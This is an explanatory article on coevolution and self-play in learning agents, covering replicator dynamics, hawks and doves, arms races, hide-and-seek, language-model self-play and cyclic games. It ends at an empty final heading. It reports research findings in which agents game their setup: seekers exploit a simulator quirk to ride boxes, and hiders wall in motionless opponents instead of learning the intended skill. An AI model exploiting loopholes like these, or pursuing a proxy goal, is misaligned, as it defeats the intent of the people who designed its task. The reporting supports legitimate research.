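# Coevolutionary fitness and runaway selection in populations of learning agents

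## Fitness that depends on other agents

Coevolution is evolution in which the success of one agent depends on other agents that are also evolving. Foxes and hares coevolve, as do parasites and their hosts, and males of the same species that fight each other for territory. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have bred programs in the same way, by making them compete, copying the winners with small changes, and running the competition again. The programs may be simple steering rules, neural networks that play video games or, more recently, language models. The standard each program has to meet depends on the other programs, so it changes as they evolve.

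Selection requires only that agents differ, that copies resemble their originals, and that the differences affect how many copies each agent leaves. For example, a programmer with a hundred maze-solving programs runs selection by deleting the fifty slowest and replacing them with slightly altered copies of the fifty fastest. An agent's *fitness* is whatever decides how many copies or descendants it leaves in the next round. For the maze programs, it is how fast they reach the exit.

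Biologists distinguish absolute from relative fitness. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes absolute fitness as a property of one genotype that predicts whether its numbers will rise or fall, and relative fitness as a property of a pair of genotypes that predicts how the share of one will change against the other. Measuring relative fitness directly therefore means growing the two genotypes together. People who breed artificial agents usually hold the population at a fixed size, so each copy one agent gains replaces another agent, and only relative fitness matters. A maze-solving program that gets 10% faster while the rest get 20% faster will become rarer.

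### Learning inside evolution

Many agents also learn during their lifetimes, so a fast process runs inside a slow one. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, call evolution the outer loop and learning the inner loop. For example, evolution gave rats a liking for sugar over many generations, and a single rat can learn in an afternoon which arm of a maze has sugar in it. Learning changes the rat's *policy*, the rule that takes it from what it senses to what it does. Evolution changed, among other things, its *reward function*, the signal that its learning maximises.

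Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, built both loops into a training method at DeepMind. A population of networks trains at the same time, each with its own hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which an engineer would otherwise choose by hand). At intervals, each network's performance is measured and compared with that of the others. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) calls this measurement "fitness". A network that lags replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better network, randomly alters the copied hyperparameters, and continues training. If ten networks start with ten learning rates, the one whose rate is far too high soon becomes a near copy of one that is doing well.

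Population-based training does not require the networks to interact. In one of the 2017 experiments, networks translated English into German and were selected by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The score of a given translation did not depend on the other networks. Population-based training becomes coevolution when networks are scored on matches against other members of the population.

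Self-play is a simpler way to get the same effect. An agent trains against current or past copies of itself, as when a chess program plays both sides of the board and learns from the result, so each improvement also gives it a harder opponent. Self-play can be unstable, so Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, instead trained a population of 30 agents in parallel. The agents played capture the flag, a team game inside the shooter Quake III Arena, with team-mates and opponents both drawn from the population. The researchers replaced weak agents with mutated copies of stronger ones. Their matchmaking favoured players of similar skill, because agents learn very little from a match whose result is already certain.

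### A maze and a duel

A program's time to exit a fixed maze depends on the program and the maze, so times from the first and thousandth generations can be compared directly to measure progress. In a duel, a program's score also depends on its opponent, so scores from different generations may not be comparable.

Reynolds, in *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* (1994), evolved programs that steer a simulated vehicle in a two-player game of tag. Earlier work by John Koza had scored pursuers and evaders against a ready-made optimal player, which is a maze in the sense used here. Reynolds instead scored each new program against six others picked at random from the population, playing four games against each. A program's fitness was the average fraction of time it spent not being "it". Exactly one player is "it" at any moment, so the two scores in a game always add up to 100%, and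 the average score of a population that plays itself stays at 50% however good or bad its members are.

Reynolds knew the optimal strategy for so simple a vehicle (turn straight towards the evader, or straight away from the pursuer), but a program's survival did not depend directly on how close it came to that strategy. Early in one run, pursuers that lurched about erratically did well enough, because many of the evaders wandered aimlessly and the lurchers could creep up on them. Then evaders appeared that ran straight ahead whenever the pursuer was behind them. Because both vehicles moved at the same speed in that run, even the best pursuers could no longer catch a competent evader. Lurching became less effective because the evaders had improved, though the lurchers were no worse than before. Reynolds also noted that a score becomes less relevant over time, because the population it was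 earned against changes. He made half of all deletions at random, partly so that a mediocre program with one lucky score could not stay in the population indefinitely.

Biologists call selection *frequency-dependent* when the fitness of a type depends on how common the various types are. Under negative frequency dependence, a type does better when it is rare. A feint in a duel, for example, fools opponents who seldom meet it but fails once everyone has practised against it. Under positive frequency dependence, a type does better when it is common. Warning colours protect an insect only if local birds have already learnt to avoid the pattern, and driving on the left is safer when most other drivers do the same.

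### The replicator equation

The standard mathematics for this starts from a count. Let $n_i$ be the number of agents that use strategy $i$, and suppose that they multiply at rate $f_i$, so that $\dot n_i = f_i n_i$ (the dot means rate of change over time). Divide by the total number of agents to get the share $x_i$ that uses strategy $i$, differentiate, and the total drops out:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f}), \qquad \bar{f} = \sum_j x_j f_j .$$

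This is the replicator equation. The left side is the rate at which $x_i$, the share of strategy $i$, grows or shrinks. The right side includes the factor $x_i$ because copies come from existing agents, so a strategy that nobody uses stays at zero. The equation therefore describes selection without mutation. The fitness of strategy $i$ is $f_i$, which may depend on every share in the population, and $\bar f$ is the average fitness, with each strategy weighted by its share. A strategy spreads if its fitness is above the average, so a strategy with a fitness of 5 shrinks in a population whose average is 6.

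With only two strategies, in shares $x$ and $1-x$, the equation reduces to

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(f_1 - f_2),$$

so the sign of the change depends only on which of the two is ahead. Crowding does not matter either, provided that it slows everyone equally. *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games* includes such a crowding term in the growth of two competing types, and it cancels when the equation for their shares comes out.

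### Hawks and doves

In the best-known example, John Maynard Smith and George Price asked in 1973 why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. They showed that selection on individuals is enough to limit fighting, as Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) recount in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*. The usual explanation had been that unrestrained fighting would be bad for the species.

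Two animals compete for a prize worth 2 points. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers a serious injury, which subtracts 4 points, while a dove backs down from a fight. Two doves split the prize and get 1 point each. When a dove meets a hawk, the dove retreats with 0 and the hawk gets 2. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, for an average of −1.

| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
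|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −1 | 2 |
| a dove | 0 | 1 |

(Negative numbers are harmless here. The payoffs add to a baseline rate of reproduction that everyone shares, and the baseline cancels in $f_i - \bar f$.)

Now let a share $p$ of the population be hawks, and let animals meet at random. A hawk meets another hawk with probability $p$ and a dove with probability $1-p$, so it earns on average

$$f_H = -p + 2(1-p) = 2 - 3p,$$

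while a dove earns

$$f_D = 0 \cdot p + 1\cdot(1-p) = 1 - p.$$

Hawks have a fitness advantage over doves of $1 - 2p$, which is positive when hawks are in the minority, negative when they are in the majority, and zero at $p = 1/2$. The replicator equation becomes $\dot p = p(1-p)(1-2p)$, so any population that starts with both types converges to half hawks and half doves.

A hawk's fitness depends on how common hawks are, even if its behaviour never changes. When 10% of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 1.7 and a dove earns 0.9, so hawks spread. When 90% are hawks, a hawk earns −0.7 and a dove earns 0.1, so hawks decline. A policy's fitness is therefore defined only relative to a particular population. Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, it can keep out a few mutants that use another. Neither hawk nor dove is evolutionarily stable,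 because a lone hawk among doves earns 2 while the doves earn 1, and a lone dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks earn −1.

The average payoff of the whole population is $p(2-3p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p^2$. It is 1 in a population of doves and 1/2 at the balance point. So selection takes a population of doves with a few hawks to a state where the average payoff is about half what it was, even though the strategy with the higher payoff spread at each step.

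Tarnita and Traulsen mainly warn against relying too heavily on this equation. It assumes that the game is the only source of differences in fitness, and they show that the predicted outcome can change completely when one type also multiplies faster for reasons unrelated to the game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the replicator equation has defectors drive cooperators out, but cooperators can persist if their growth rate outside the game is high enough. The same applies to artificial agents when a breeder scores them on both duels and fixed tests. Suppose doves get a bonus $d$ from a fixed test. The hawk's lead falls to $1 - 2p - d$ and the balance point moves to $p = (1-d)/2$, which is a quarter hawks for $d = 1/2$ and none for $d = 1$. The outcome therefore depends on how much of the score comes from other agents, as well as on the rules of the duel.

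### Fitness, reward function and goal

An agent that learns has a reward function as well as a fitness, and people easily run the two together. The capture-the-flag agents keep them apart in an unusually explicit way. Jaderberg and colleagues wrote down two quantities for each agent $p$ (here a label, no longer a share of hawks). In simplified form they are

$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w_p(\rho_{p,t})\Big], \qquad J_{\text{outer}} = \mathbb{P}(\text{agent } p\text{'s team wins}).$$

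The agent's learning maximises the inner quantity. The game awards points $\rho$ for events such as capturing a flag, $w_p$ is the agent's private conversion of those points into reward, and the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Selection uses the outer quantity, which depends only on whether the team won. The outer loop adjusts $w_p$ itself, so agents whose private rewards lead them to win pass those rewards on. The method uses both signals because one win or loss at the end of a five-minute match gives very little information about which of thousands of actions helped. A comparison agent that trained on the match result alone learned nothing.

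Even against a fixed test, fitness and the learning objective can differ. Jaderberg and colleagues (2017) give a toy problem in which fitness is $Q = 1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$, highest when both parameters are zero, but learners can only maximize a surrogate that weights the two squared terms differently. One learner's surrogate gives zero weight to $\theta_1$, and the other's gives zero weight to $\theta_0$. Both start at (0.9, 0.9), and each brings one parameter to zero and gets stuck at a $Q$ of about 0.4. If one learner then copies the other's parameters and continues learning with its own surrogate, the remaining parameter also shrinks and $Q$ climbs towards 1.2.

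In that problem $Q$ is fixed. Abrantes and colleagues call a reward function aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises fitness, but they point out that in a population of evolving agents, each agent's environment includes the policies of all the others. The best reward function for an agent therefore changes as the others change, and the evolution of the reward function has no clear fixed point.

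A *goal*, as distinct from fitness and reward, is what a trained agent pursues across situations, including situations absent from its training. In humans, for example, ancestors who ate energy-rich food left more descendants (fitness), sweetness is pleasant (reward), and a person on a diet turns down cake (goal). Suppose selection has favoured an artificial agent for winning matches, and the agent was rewarded for tagging opponents. It might have come to pursue winning, or tagging. Both goals could produce the same play in the training matches, so its win and reward records would not show which one it had. The two goals would lead to different play in a match that its team can win only by leaving opponents alone. Whether agents bred by competition would care about competing is a question about their goals, so facts about their fitness cannot settle it without a further argument about what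 training does to the agent.

### Four possible outcomes

Hawks and doves settle into a steady mixture, but other populations behave differently. In an arms race, each side's improvement rewards further improvement by the other, and both may develop skills that a fixed test would not have required. In cycling, the population moves from one strategy to the next and returns to the first without improving overall. This can happen when A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C (intransitivity). In runaway selection, some agents choose others by a trait, and the trait and the preference for it reinforce each other well past the point where the trait is useful. Because only relative fitness counts, an agent can also get ahead by making its rivals do worse. Biologists call this spite when the agent also harms itself.

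## Arms races between competing agents

*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) describes how an adaptation in one lineage changes the selection on another, which may respond with a counter-adaptation. If this goes on in both directions, the result can be a runaway escalation, or arms race. For example, suppose that foxes catch the slowest hares. The surviving hares are faster on average, and so are their young. Foxes that used to live on slow hares now go hungry, so faster foxes leave more cubs, and speed becomes even more valuable to hares.

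Dawkins and Krebs classified arms races as symmetric or asymmetric, and as within one species or between two. In a symmetric race, both sides compete at the same thing, as when trees grow taller to get out of each other's shade. In an asymmetric race, they do different things, as foxes and hares do. Their example of an asymmetric race between species is the one between brood parasites such as cuckoos, which lay eggs in other birds' nests, and the birds that own the nests. One side may also adapt faster because selection on it is stronger. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle, because a hare that loses the chase dies, while a fox that loses it only misses a meal.

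Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *MatrixWorld*, describe four ways Dawkins and Krebs thought an arms race could end. One side may drive the other extinct, one side may reach its own best design first, the two may settle into an equilibrium, or they may cycle, as predator and prey robots did in experiments in the 1990s. During the race, neither side's success rate has to rise. For example, if foxes and hares both get 10% faster, foxes catch about as many hares as before.

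The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973 to explain why, in the fossil record, long-established groups seemed no safer from extinction than new ones. According to the hypothesis, a species has to keep adapting just to hold its place among competitors that are adapting too. The name comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same spot. These adaptations need not make a species faster or cleverer in general, so the hypothesis covers cycling between traits as well as escalation.

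### Why an equal opponent teaches most

A small model shows why it helps a learner to have an opponent that improves along with it, as in self-play. Give the learner a skill $a$ and its opponent a skill $b$, and let the learner's chance of winning be

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}},$$

which is a half when the two are equal. If the learner's skill rises slightly, its chance of winning rises at the rate $P(1-P)$. That rate is 0.25 against an equal opponent. When the learner is 4 points ahead, it wins 98% of its games and the rate is only 0.018, so a better player and a slightly worse one get almost the same results, and there is little for selection or learning to work on. A learner that is 4 points behind has the same problem.

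Suppose the learner improves in proportion to this rate. Against a fixed opponent that it already beats easily, each further point of skill takes about 2.7 times as long as the last. When the learner plays a copy of itself, $b$ rises with $a$, so the rate stays at 0.25 and skill grows steadily. The designer specifies only what counts as winning, and the intermediate tasks, such as beating an opponent that has just learned to block the usual attack, come from the opponent.

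The model assumes that skill is a single number, so that whoever beats a strong player also beats a weak one, and that there is always more skill to gain. Rock-paper-scissors violates the first assumption. Noughts and crosses violates the second, because two perfect players always draw.

### Sorting networks and their parasites

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, used a race of this kind to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of instructions, each of which compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Hillis's aim was to sort any 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. The best known network needed 65 comparisons in 1962, 63 in 1964, and 60 by the end of 1969. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any sequence, so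 $2^{16}$ = 65,536 tests are enough to check a network with 16 inputs.

Hillis evolved a population of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. He scored each network on a random sample of test cases, removed the worse half, and bred the rest with their neighbours on a grid. To help the search, he started every network with the 32 comparisons that most of the best known designs share. The best network this produced needed 65 comparisons. Hillis saw two reasons the search did no better. A fairly good network would spread over a region of the grid, and then almost any change to it made it worse. Also, after a few generations nearly every network passed nearly every test, so the scores hardly separated good networks from better ones.

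Hillis then let the test cases evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test cases, scored by how many the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. If a flawed network became common, parasites that exposed its flaw multiplied, and networks with that flaw scored worse. This negative frequency dependence kept the population from settling on one mediocre design. Tests that every network passed died out, so a few tests per network were enough. The best network from these runs needed 61 comparisons.

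The 61-comparison network that Hillis evolved with parasites improves on the 65 comparisons he reached without them, and anyone can verify this without reference to the parasites. But it uses one more comparison than the network from 1969, and more than half of it was in place at the start. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, complains that Hillis did not measure performance properly and that his judgements seem loose and intuitive. Hillis reports the best network from each method but not how many runs he made of either. The runs with parasites continued for tens of thousands of generations, so part of the improvement may come from a longer search.

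### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, ran a much larger arms race at OpenAI, between learning agents. An autocurriculum is a series of tasks that competing agents create for one another. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers could not move and no agent received any reward. After that, each hider got +1 for every step when all the hiders were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. Agents were not rewarded for using boxes or ramps. The only other reward term was a penalty for straying too far from the play area.

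In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders at first ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to push boxes together into forts and lock them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. About 10 million games later, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building. The researchers expected the race to end at this point, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it to the fort. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along while gripping the box under its feet. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

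The reward curves were not enough to show that these were new strategies. As in Reynolds's game of tag, both sides can improve without any change in the scores. The hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues therefore watched the games and tracked how much the objects were moved and locked. When forts appeared, hiders moved and locked many more boxes during the preparation phase. When seekers learned to use ramps, ramps moved more in the main phase. Box riding showed up only as a slight increase in box movement in the main phase, and the defence against it as more locked boxes during preparation. The researchers recorded these measurements over three training runs and concede that they are ambiguous too, since the distance a box moves does not show where it went or why.

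Skills from the game carried over only weakly to other tasks. Baker and colleagues trained the agents further on five new tasks in the same simulated world. On three of them (returning to a starting point after locking a box, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites), the agents did slightly better than agents trained from scratch or agents first rewarded for exploring. In building a shelter around a cylinder, which sounds closest to what hiders do, they learned a little more slowly than agents trained from scratch and ended up no better.

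### Language models that play against themselves

By 2025, researchers were using self-play to improve language models at things other than games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. A single model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. It was rewarded only at the end of the game, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training lasted only 400 steps of 128 samples each.

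The reward needed one correction. The player who moves first in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good play than a win from the other. Liu and colleagues keep a running average $b$ of the results for each game and each side, and train on the difference between the result and that average:

$$b \leftarrow \alpha b + (1-\alpha)R, \qquad A = R - b,$$

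where $R$ is the result of the game and $\alpha$ sets how slowly the average moves. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning collapsed from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing early in training.

To see whether anything transferred, the researchers tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly of competition mathematics and science questions. None of the games contains such questions. For comparison, they also trained copies of the models to imitate 25,000 expert game records. The averages over the eight benchmarks, in per cent, were:

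| Model | Before | After imitating experts | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The top three are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little training in answering questions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the last two, which had already had such training, gained 2.0 and 1.4. One explanation is that self-play mostly brought out reasoning habits that the base models had picked up from text but seldom used. Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's score from 34.0 to 43.4. A three-card game seems unlikely to teach olympiad mathematics, but it could easily teach a model to go through the possible cases before answering. Liu and colleagues found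 some support for this explanation when they had another language model label the reasoning. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values, which is most of what poker requires, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

Other 2025 projects changed what the model competes at. According to Liu and colleagues, Absolute Zero generates coding tasks that a model answers in a single turn, and Foundation Model Self-Play uses large models to evolve game-playing programs instead of having the models play directly.

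### When the opponent stops improving

If self-play helps because the opponent improves along with the learner, training against a fixed opponent should help less. Liu and colleagues tested this by training models against fixed opponents. Against an opponent that moved at random, performance collapsed. Against a fixed copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the learner's win rate rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, but its benchmark scores improved less than those of the self-play model and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that the learner had found weaknesses in that particular opponent. Better general play could equally explain the rising win rate, so their conclusion depends on the benchmark scores.

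Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, reports a similar result for an adversarial curriculum, in which one agent learns to make problems for others. Four defenders moved along one end of a board while an attacker spent energy to create enemy units, choosing traits such as each unit's lane, speed and health. Both sides learned for 500 games, and Hill repeated this 100 times. In more than 90% of games, the attacker came to send units down both edges at once and to put one unit directly behind another in the same lane. The defenders learned to spread out and to concentrate their fire. When Hill trained either side against an opponent that acted at random, these tactics appeared in only 9% to 21% of games.

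Hill describes this as evidence that progress stalls when one side *stops* adapting, but the random opponents never adapted, so the experiment compares a learning opponent with an incompetent one. One could test the claim by freezing a trained attacker halfway through training and checking whether the defenders kept improving. The tactic counts also depend on game length. An attacker trained against random defenders won in 14 steps on average, while games between two trained sides lasted 83, so the first attacker had much less time to try anything. The attacker trained against learning defenders used its two tactics about 25 times as often per game, but only about four times as often per step. That difference is still large, but this is a workshop paper on short runs, and its plot of rising and falling survival times illustrates the typical pattern and doesn't show data from a run.

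### Speed instead of care

Competition can also make agents worse at judging their options. *The Janus face of Darwinian competition* (Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig, 2015) simulates this with an agent that holds an urn whose average payout it knows and can sample from another whose average it does not know. The averages range from 1 to 4 points. After each sample, the agent keeps its own urn, takes the other, or draws again. More samples give a better estimate, especially if the payouts vary a lot. Hintze and colleagues evolved populations of 1,024 agents under three sets of rules, with 100 runs of each.

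Under indirect competition, each agent chose alone, and agents competed only in that those with higher payoffs left more copies. These agents sampled often, and more often when the payouts were noisier. They earned an average of 3.12 points out of a possible 3.33.

Under direct competition, two agents sampled from the same unknown urn, and the game ended as soon as either made a decision. An agent that waited for another sample risked losing the urn to its rival. These agents sampled less and adjusted their sampling only moderately to the noise, but they still earned 3.01 points out of a possible average of 3.125.

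In the third condition, called extreme competition, the two agents sampled from each other's urns, and either could take the other's urn and leave its own. Evolution produced agents that drew exactly one sample, however noisy the payouts were. They earned 2.49 points, about what random choice gives.

The payoff in the extreme condition is weaker evidence than it looks, because two agents sharing two urns end up with one each and average 2.5 however carefully they choose. The agents' sampling is better evidence. One draw was the rational amount under these rules, as Hintze and colleagues point out, but agents that never need a second draw never evolve the ability to tell when they need one. When these agents played against randomly generated strategies, they chose about as badly as their opponents, while agents from the other two conditions chose clearly better than their opponents did.

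### General skill or skill against one rival

A race can produce only skills that are useful in its environment. Sun and colleagues give the example of a chase without tools, in which tool use will never appear however long the race lasts. Baker and colleagues found the same dependence when they simplified hide-and-seek. With randomly placed walls, all six stages of strategy appeared even with one agent on each side and a fixed set of boxes. Without walls, large and varied teams reached only four stages, and single agents only two. The researchers also thought the full game would probably not go beyond six stages, because it offers a limited number of strategies.

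For competition to make agents better at other tasks, the skills that win must also be ones those tasks need. When Baker and colleagues tested agents from each stage of hide-and-seek on new tasks, the agents got better at returning to a remembered place from stage to stage, and those from the sixth stage were 20% better at it than those from the first. Agents from before any tool use handled boxes about as well as those that had learned to build forts. Agents tracked hidden objects best at the first stage and then lost the ability. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on poker won 91.7% of its games of Pig Dice, which it had never played, against models trained on the other two games. The model trained only on negotiation won 1.1%.

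Training on all three games gave the model broader ability than training on one. Averaged over the training games and three new ones, it won 59.5% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a stronger relative of the fixed opponent, while the best single-game model won 52.9%. An ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model, without self-play, won 57.6%, so training on several games helped but did not improve much on standard training.

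Competition builds little general skill if there is an easier way to win than playing well. Taking the urn first is one such way. Baker and colleagues found another when they changed hide-and-seek so that hiders had to protect food from seekers. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This took a lot of coordination, but the skill the hiders had learned was disabling opponents who could not yet move.

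Results inside the population do not show whether a model is getting better at reasoning or only learning to beat its own habits. Liu and colleagues' self-play model won 52.3% of its games against recent versions of itself at step 16 of training and 50.9% at step 384, and either kind of learning would produce figures like these. Distinguishing the two required the eight outside benchmarks.

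## Cycling, stalling and the methods that counter them

Each agent in a series can beat the one before it without the series improving overall. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, so three wins in a row lead back to the starting move. Relations like this are called *intransitive*.

Dice can behave in the same way. In *Emerging Diversity in a Population of Evolving Intransitive Dice*, Kirkegaard and Sneppen (2022) describe three dice, each with faces that add up to 21. Die A has the faces 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, die B has 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 and die C has 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4. A beats B in 21 of the 36 possible combinations, B beats C in 21, and C beats A in 25. Kirkegaard and Sneppen also simulated 10,000 dice that competed by rolling. Copies of the winners replaced the losers, and mutations occasionally changed a face by one. When mutations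 were rare, one kind of die took over. When they were more common, many kinds coexisted, and their numbers rose and fell in cycles. So intransitivity can keep a population varied, even though it prevents lasting improvement.

### Rock-paper-scissors under selection

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by best-response self-play, switching at each step to the strategy that does best against its current one. Starting from rock, it switches to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Every version beats the one before it in every game, yet after 300 steps the program is playing rock again. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play relies on the assumption that a version which beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones.

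A population can also contain all three strategies at once. Let their shares be $r$, $p$ and $s$, and let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Rock's fitness is then $s - p$, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. The average fitness is zero, since every win is another player's loss, and the replicator equation becomes

$$\dot r = r(s-p), \qquad \dot p = p(r-s), \qquad \dot s = s(p-r).$$

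If half the population starts out playing rock and a quarter plays each of the others, paper has a fitness of 0.25 and scissors −0.25, so paper spreads and scissors decline. The spread of paper then makes rock decline, which lets scissors recover, and the cycle continues. The product $rps$ has a relative growth rate of $(s-p)+(r-s)+(p-r) = 0$, so it stays at its starting value of 1/32. The population therefore never settles at an equal split, where the product would be 1/27, and each share keeps swinging between 19% and 50%.

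Selection in separate generations makes the swings larger. Suppose that one generation multiplies each share by $1 + \eta f$, where $f$ is the strategy's fitness and $\eta$ is the strength of selection. The product $rps$ then changes by the factor

$$(1+\eta f_r)(1+\eta f_p)(1+\eta f_s).$$

The three terms average 1, and three positive numbers that average 1 have a product of at most 1. So $rps$ shrinks, and the population spirals outwards. In a finite population, one strategy eventually dies out. If that is rock, scissors beat the remaining paper and take over, so the final winner depends on which strategy happens to die out first.

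Shi, Xie and Li (2025) report an outward drift of this kind in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*. They ran an ordinary evolution strategy (an algorithm that repeatedly mutates a solution and moves towards the mutants that score well) on rock-paper-scissors. The algorithm's KL divergence from equilibrium, a measure of distance that is zero at equilibrium, rose from about 0.079 to 0.088.

### Splitting a payoff table

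Most contests involve both skill and cycles. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show how to separate the two. Let $A_{ij}$ be the margin by which player $i$ beats player $j$, so that $A_{ji} = -A_{ij}$. Define each player's skill as its average margin over all $n$ players, counting a zero against itself, and call whatever skill does not explain $C_{ij}$:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j A_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + C_{ij}.$$

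$C$ is called the cyclic part because each player's entries in it add up to zero, so advantages over some rivals are always balanced by an equal total disadvantage against others.

For example, suppose A beats B by 3, B beats C by 3, and A ties with C. The average margins are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. On skill alone, A should beat B by 1 and C by 2, and B should beat C by 1.

| Match | Actual margin | Due to skill | Remainder |
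|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B against C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C against A | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The remainder is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each win is worth 2. The squares of the actual margins add up to 18. Skill accounts for 6 of this and the cycle for 12, so by this measure the game is two-thirds cyclic.

A population of these three players would still not cycle. A never loses, so its share never falls. B eventually dies out, leaving A and any remaining copies of C, which tie. The cyclic part is large because the margins do not add up. A beats B by 3 and B beats C by 3, so A "should" beat C by 6, but it only ties. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that in many real games the stronger player wins but the sizes of the wins do not add. The cyclic part is therefore an upper limit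 on how much trouble to expect from cycles, and finding an actual loop requires checking who beats whom.

The same split works for win probabilities $P$ if the margin is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. With no cyclic part, this gives the earlier formula for the chance of beating an opponent of a given skill, which chess players know as the Elo rating system. Elo ratings can go wrong even without a loop. In an example based on one from Bertrand and colleagues, one player beats each of two others 51% of the time, and the second beats the third 99% of the time. Over one game against each rival, the first expects 1.02 wins and the second 1.48. Elo therefore rates the second player higher, and selection on average score would also favour it, although it usually loses to the first.

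Copies of a weak agent can also inflate the ratings of agents that beat it, and Balduzzi and colleagues warn in the 2018 paper that this can mislead population-based training. Their remedy, Nash averaging, weights opponents by an equilibrium of the game between the agents, so identical copies together get the weight that one copy would get alone.

A real loop also occurred among Go programs. One version of DeepMind's AlphaGo used a network that judges positions, and another used a network that suggests moves. The position-judging version won 70% of its games against the move-suggesting version, which won all of its games against an older program called Zen. Zen won 60% of its games against the position-judging version. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Adding a two-number cyclic term for each player corrected both predictions.

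### Where cycles lie in real games

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, prove that games such as Go contain enormous cycles. Their proof gives each strategy a number, which the player encodes in its opening moves. In Go, each player can use half of the board for this, and the order in which it places its stones can encode about 1,000 bits. The players then look up in a fixed table which of them should win, and the other one resigns. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle of $2^{1000}$ strategies. Even noughts and crosses allows any pattern of results among 47 strategies.

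The proof shows that long cycles exist, but not that a learner would meet them, because nobody plays like this. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore sampled about 1,000 players per game from search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. They found an equilibrium mixture of the whole sample, put the strategies it used in a top group, removed them, and repeated this with the rest. The groups were small at the top and bottom and largest in the middle. This is the spinning top of the title, whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. In Blotto, a game in which players divide a budget between several battlefields, the groups instead kept growing towards the top, because good play means mixing over many divisions.

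Records of human play fit the spinning-top shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds this shape by counting the three-way cycles through each strategy, and *JiangJun* (2023) finds it in online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

The width of the spinning top determines how many opponents a learner needs. Czarnecki and colleagues started with a few of the weakest strategies in each sample and repeatedly replaced the oldest one with a strategy that beat the rest on average. To make the test hard, they always chose the weakest such strategy. Small populations cycled in all the real games, but populations above a critical size reached the best strategy in almost all of them. No size was enough in a purely cyclic game, while a single strategy, as in ordinary self-play, was enough in a game of pure skill. This may explain why it helps to begin training by imitating human experts,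 since a learner that starts at a high skill level has fewer styles of play to cover.

### Selection without a useful signal

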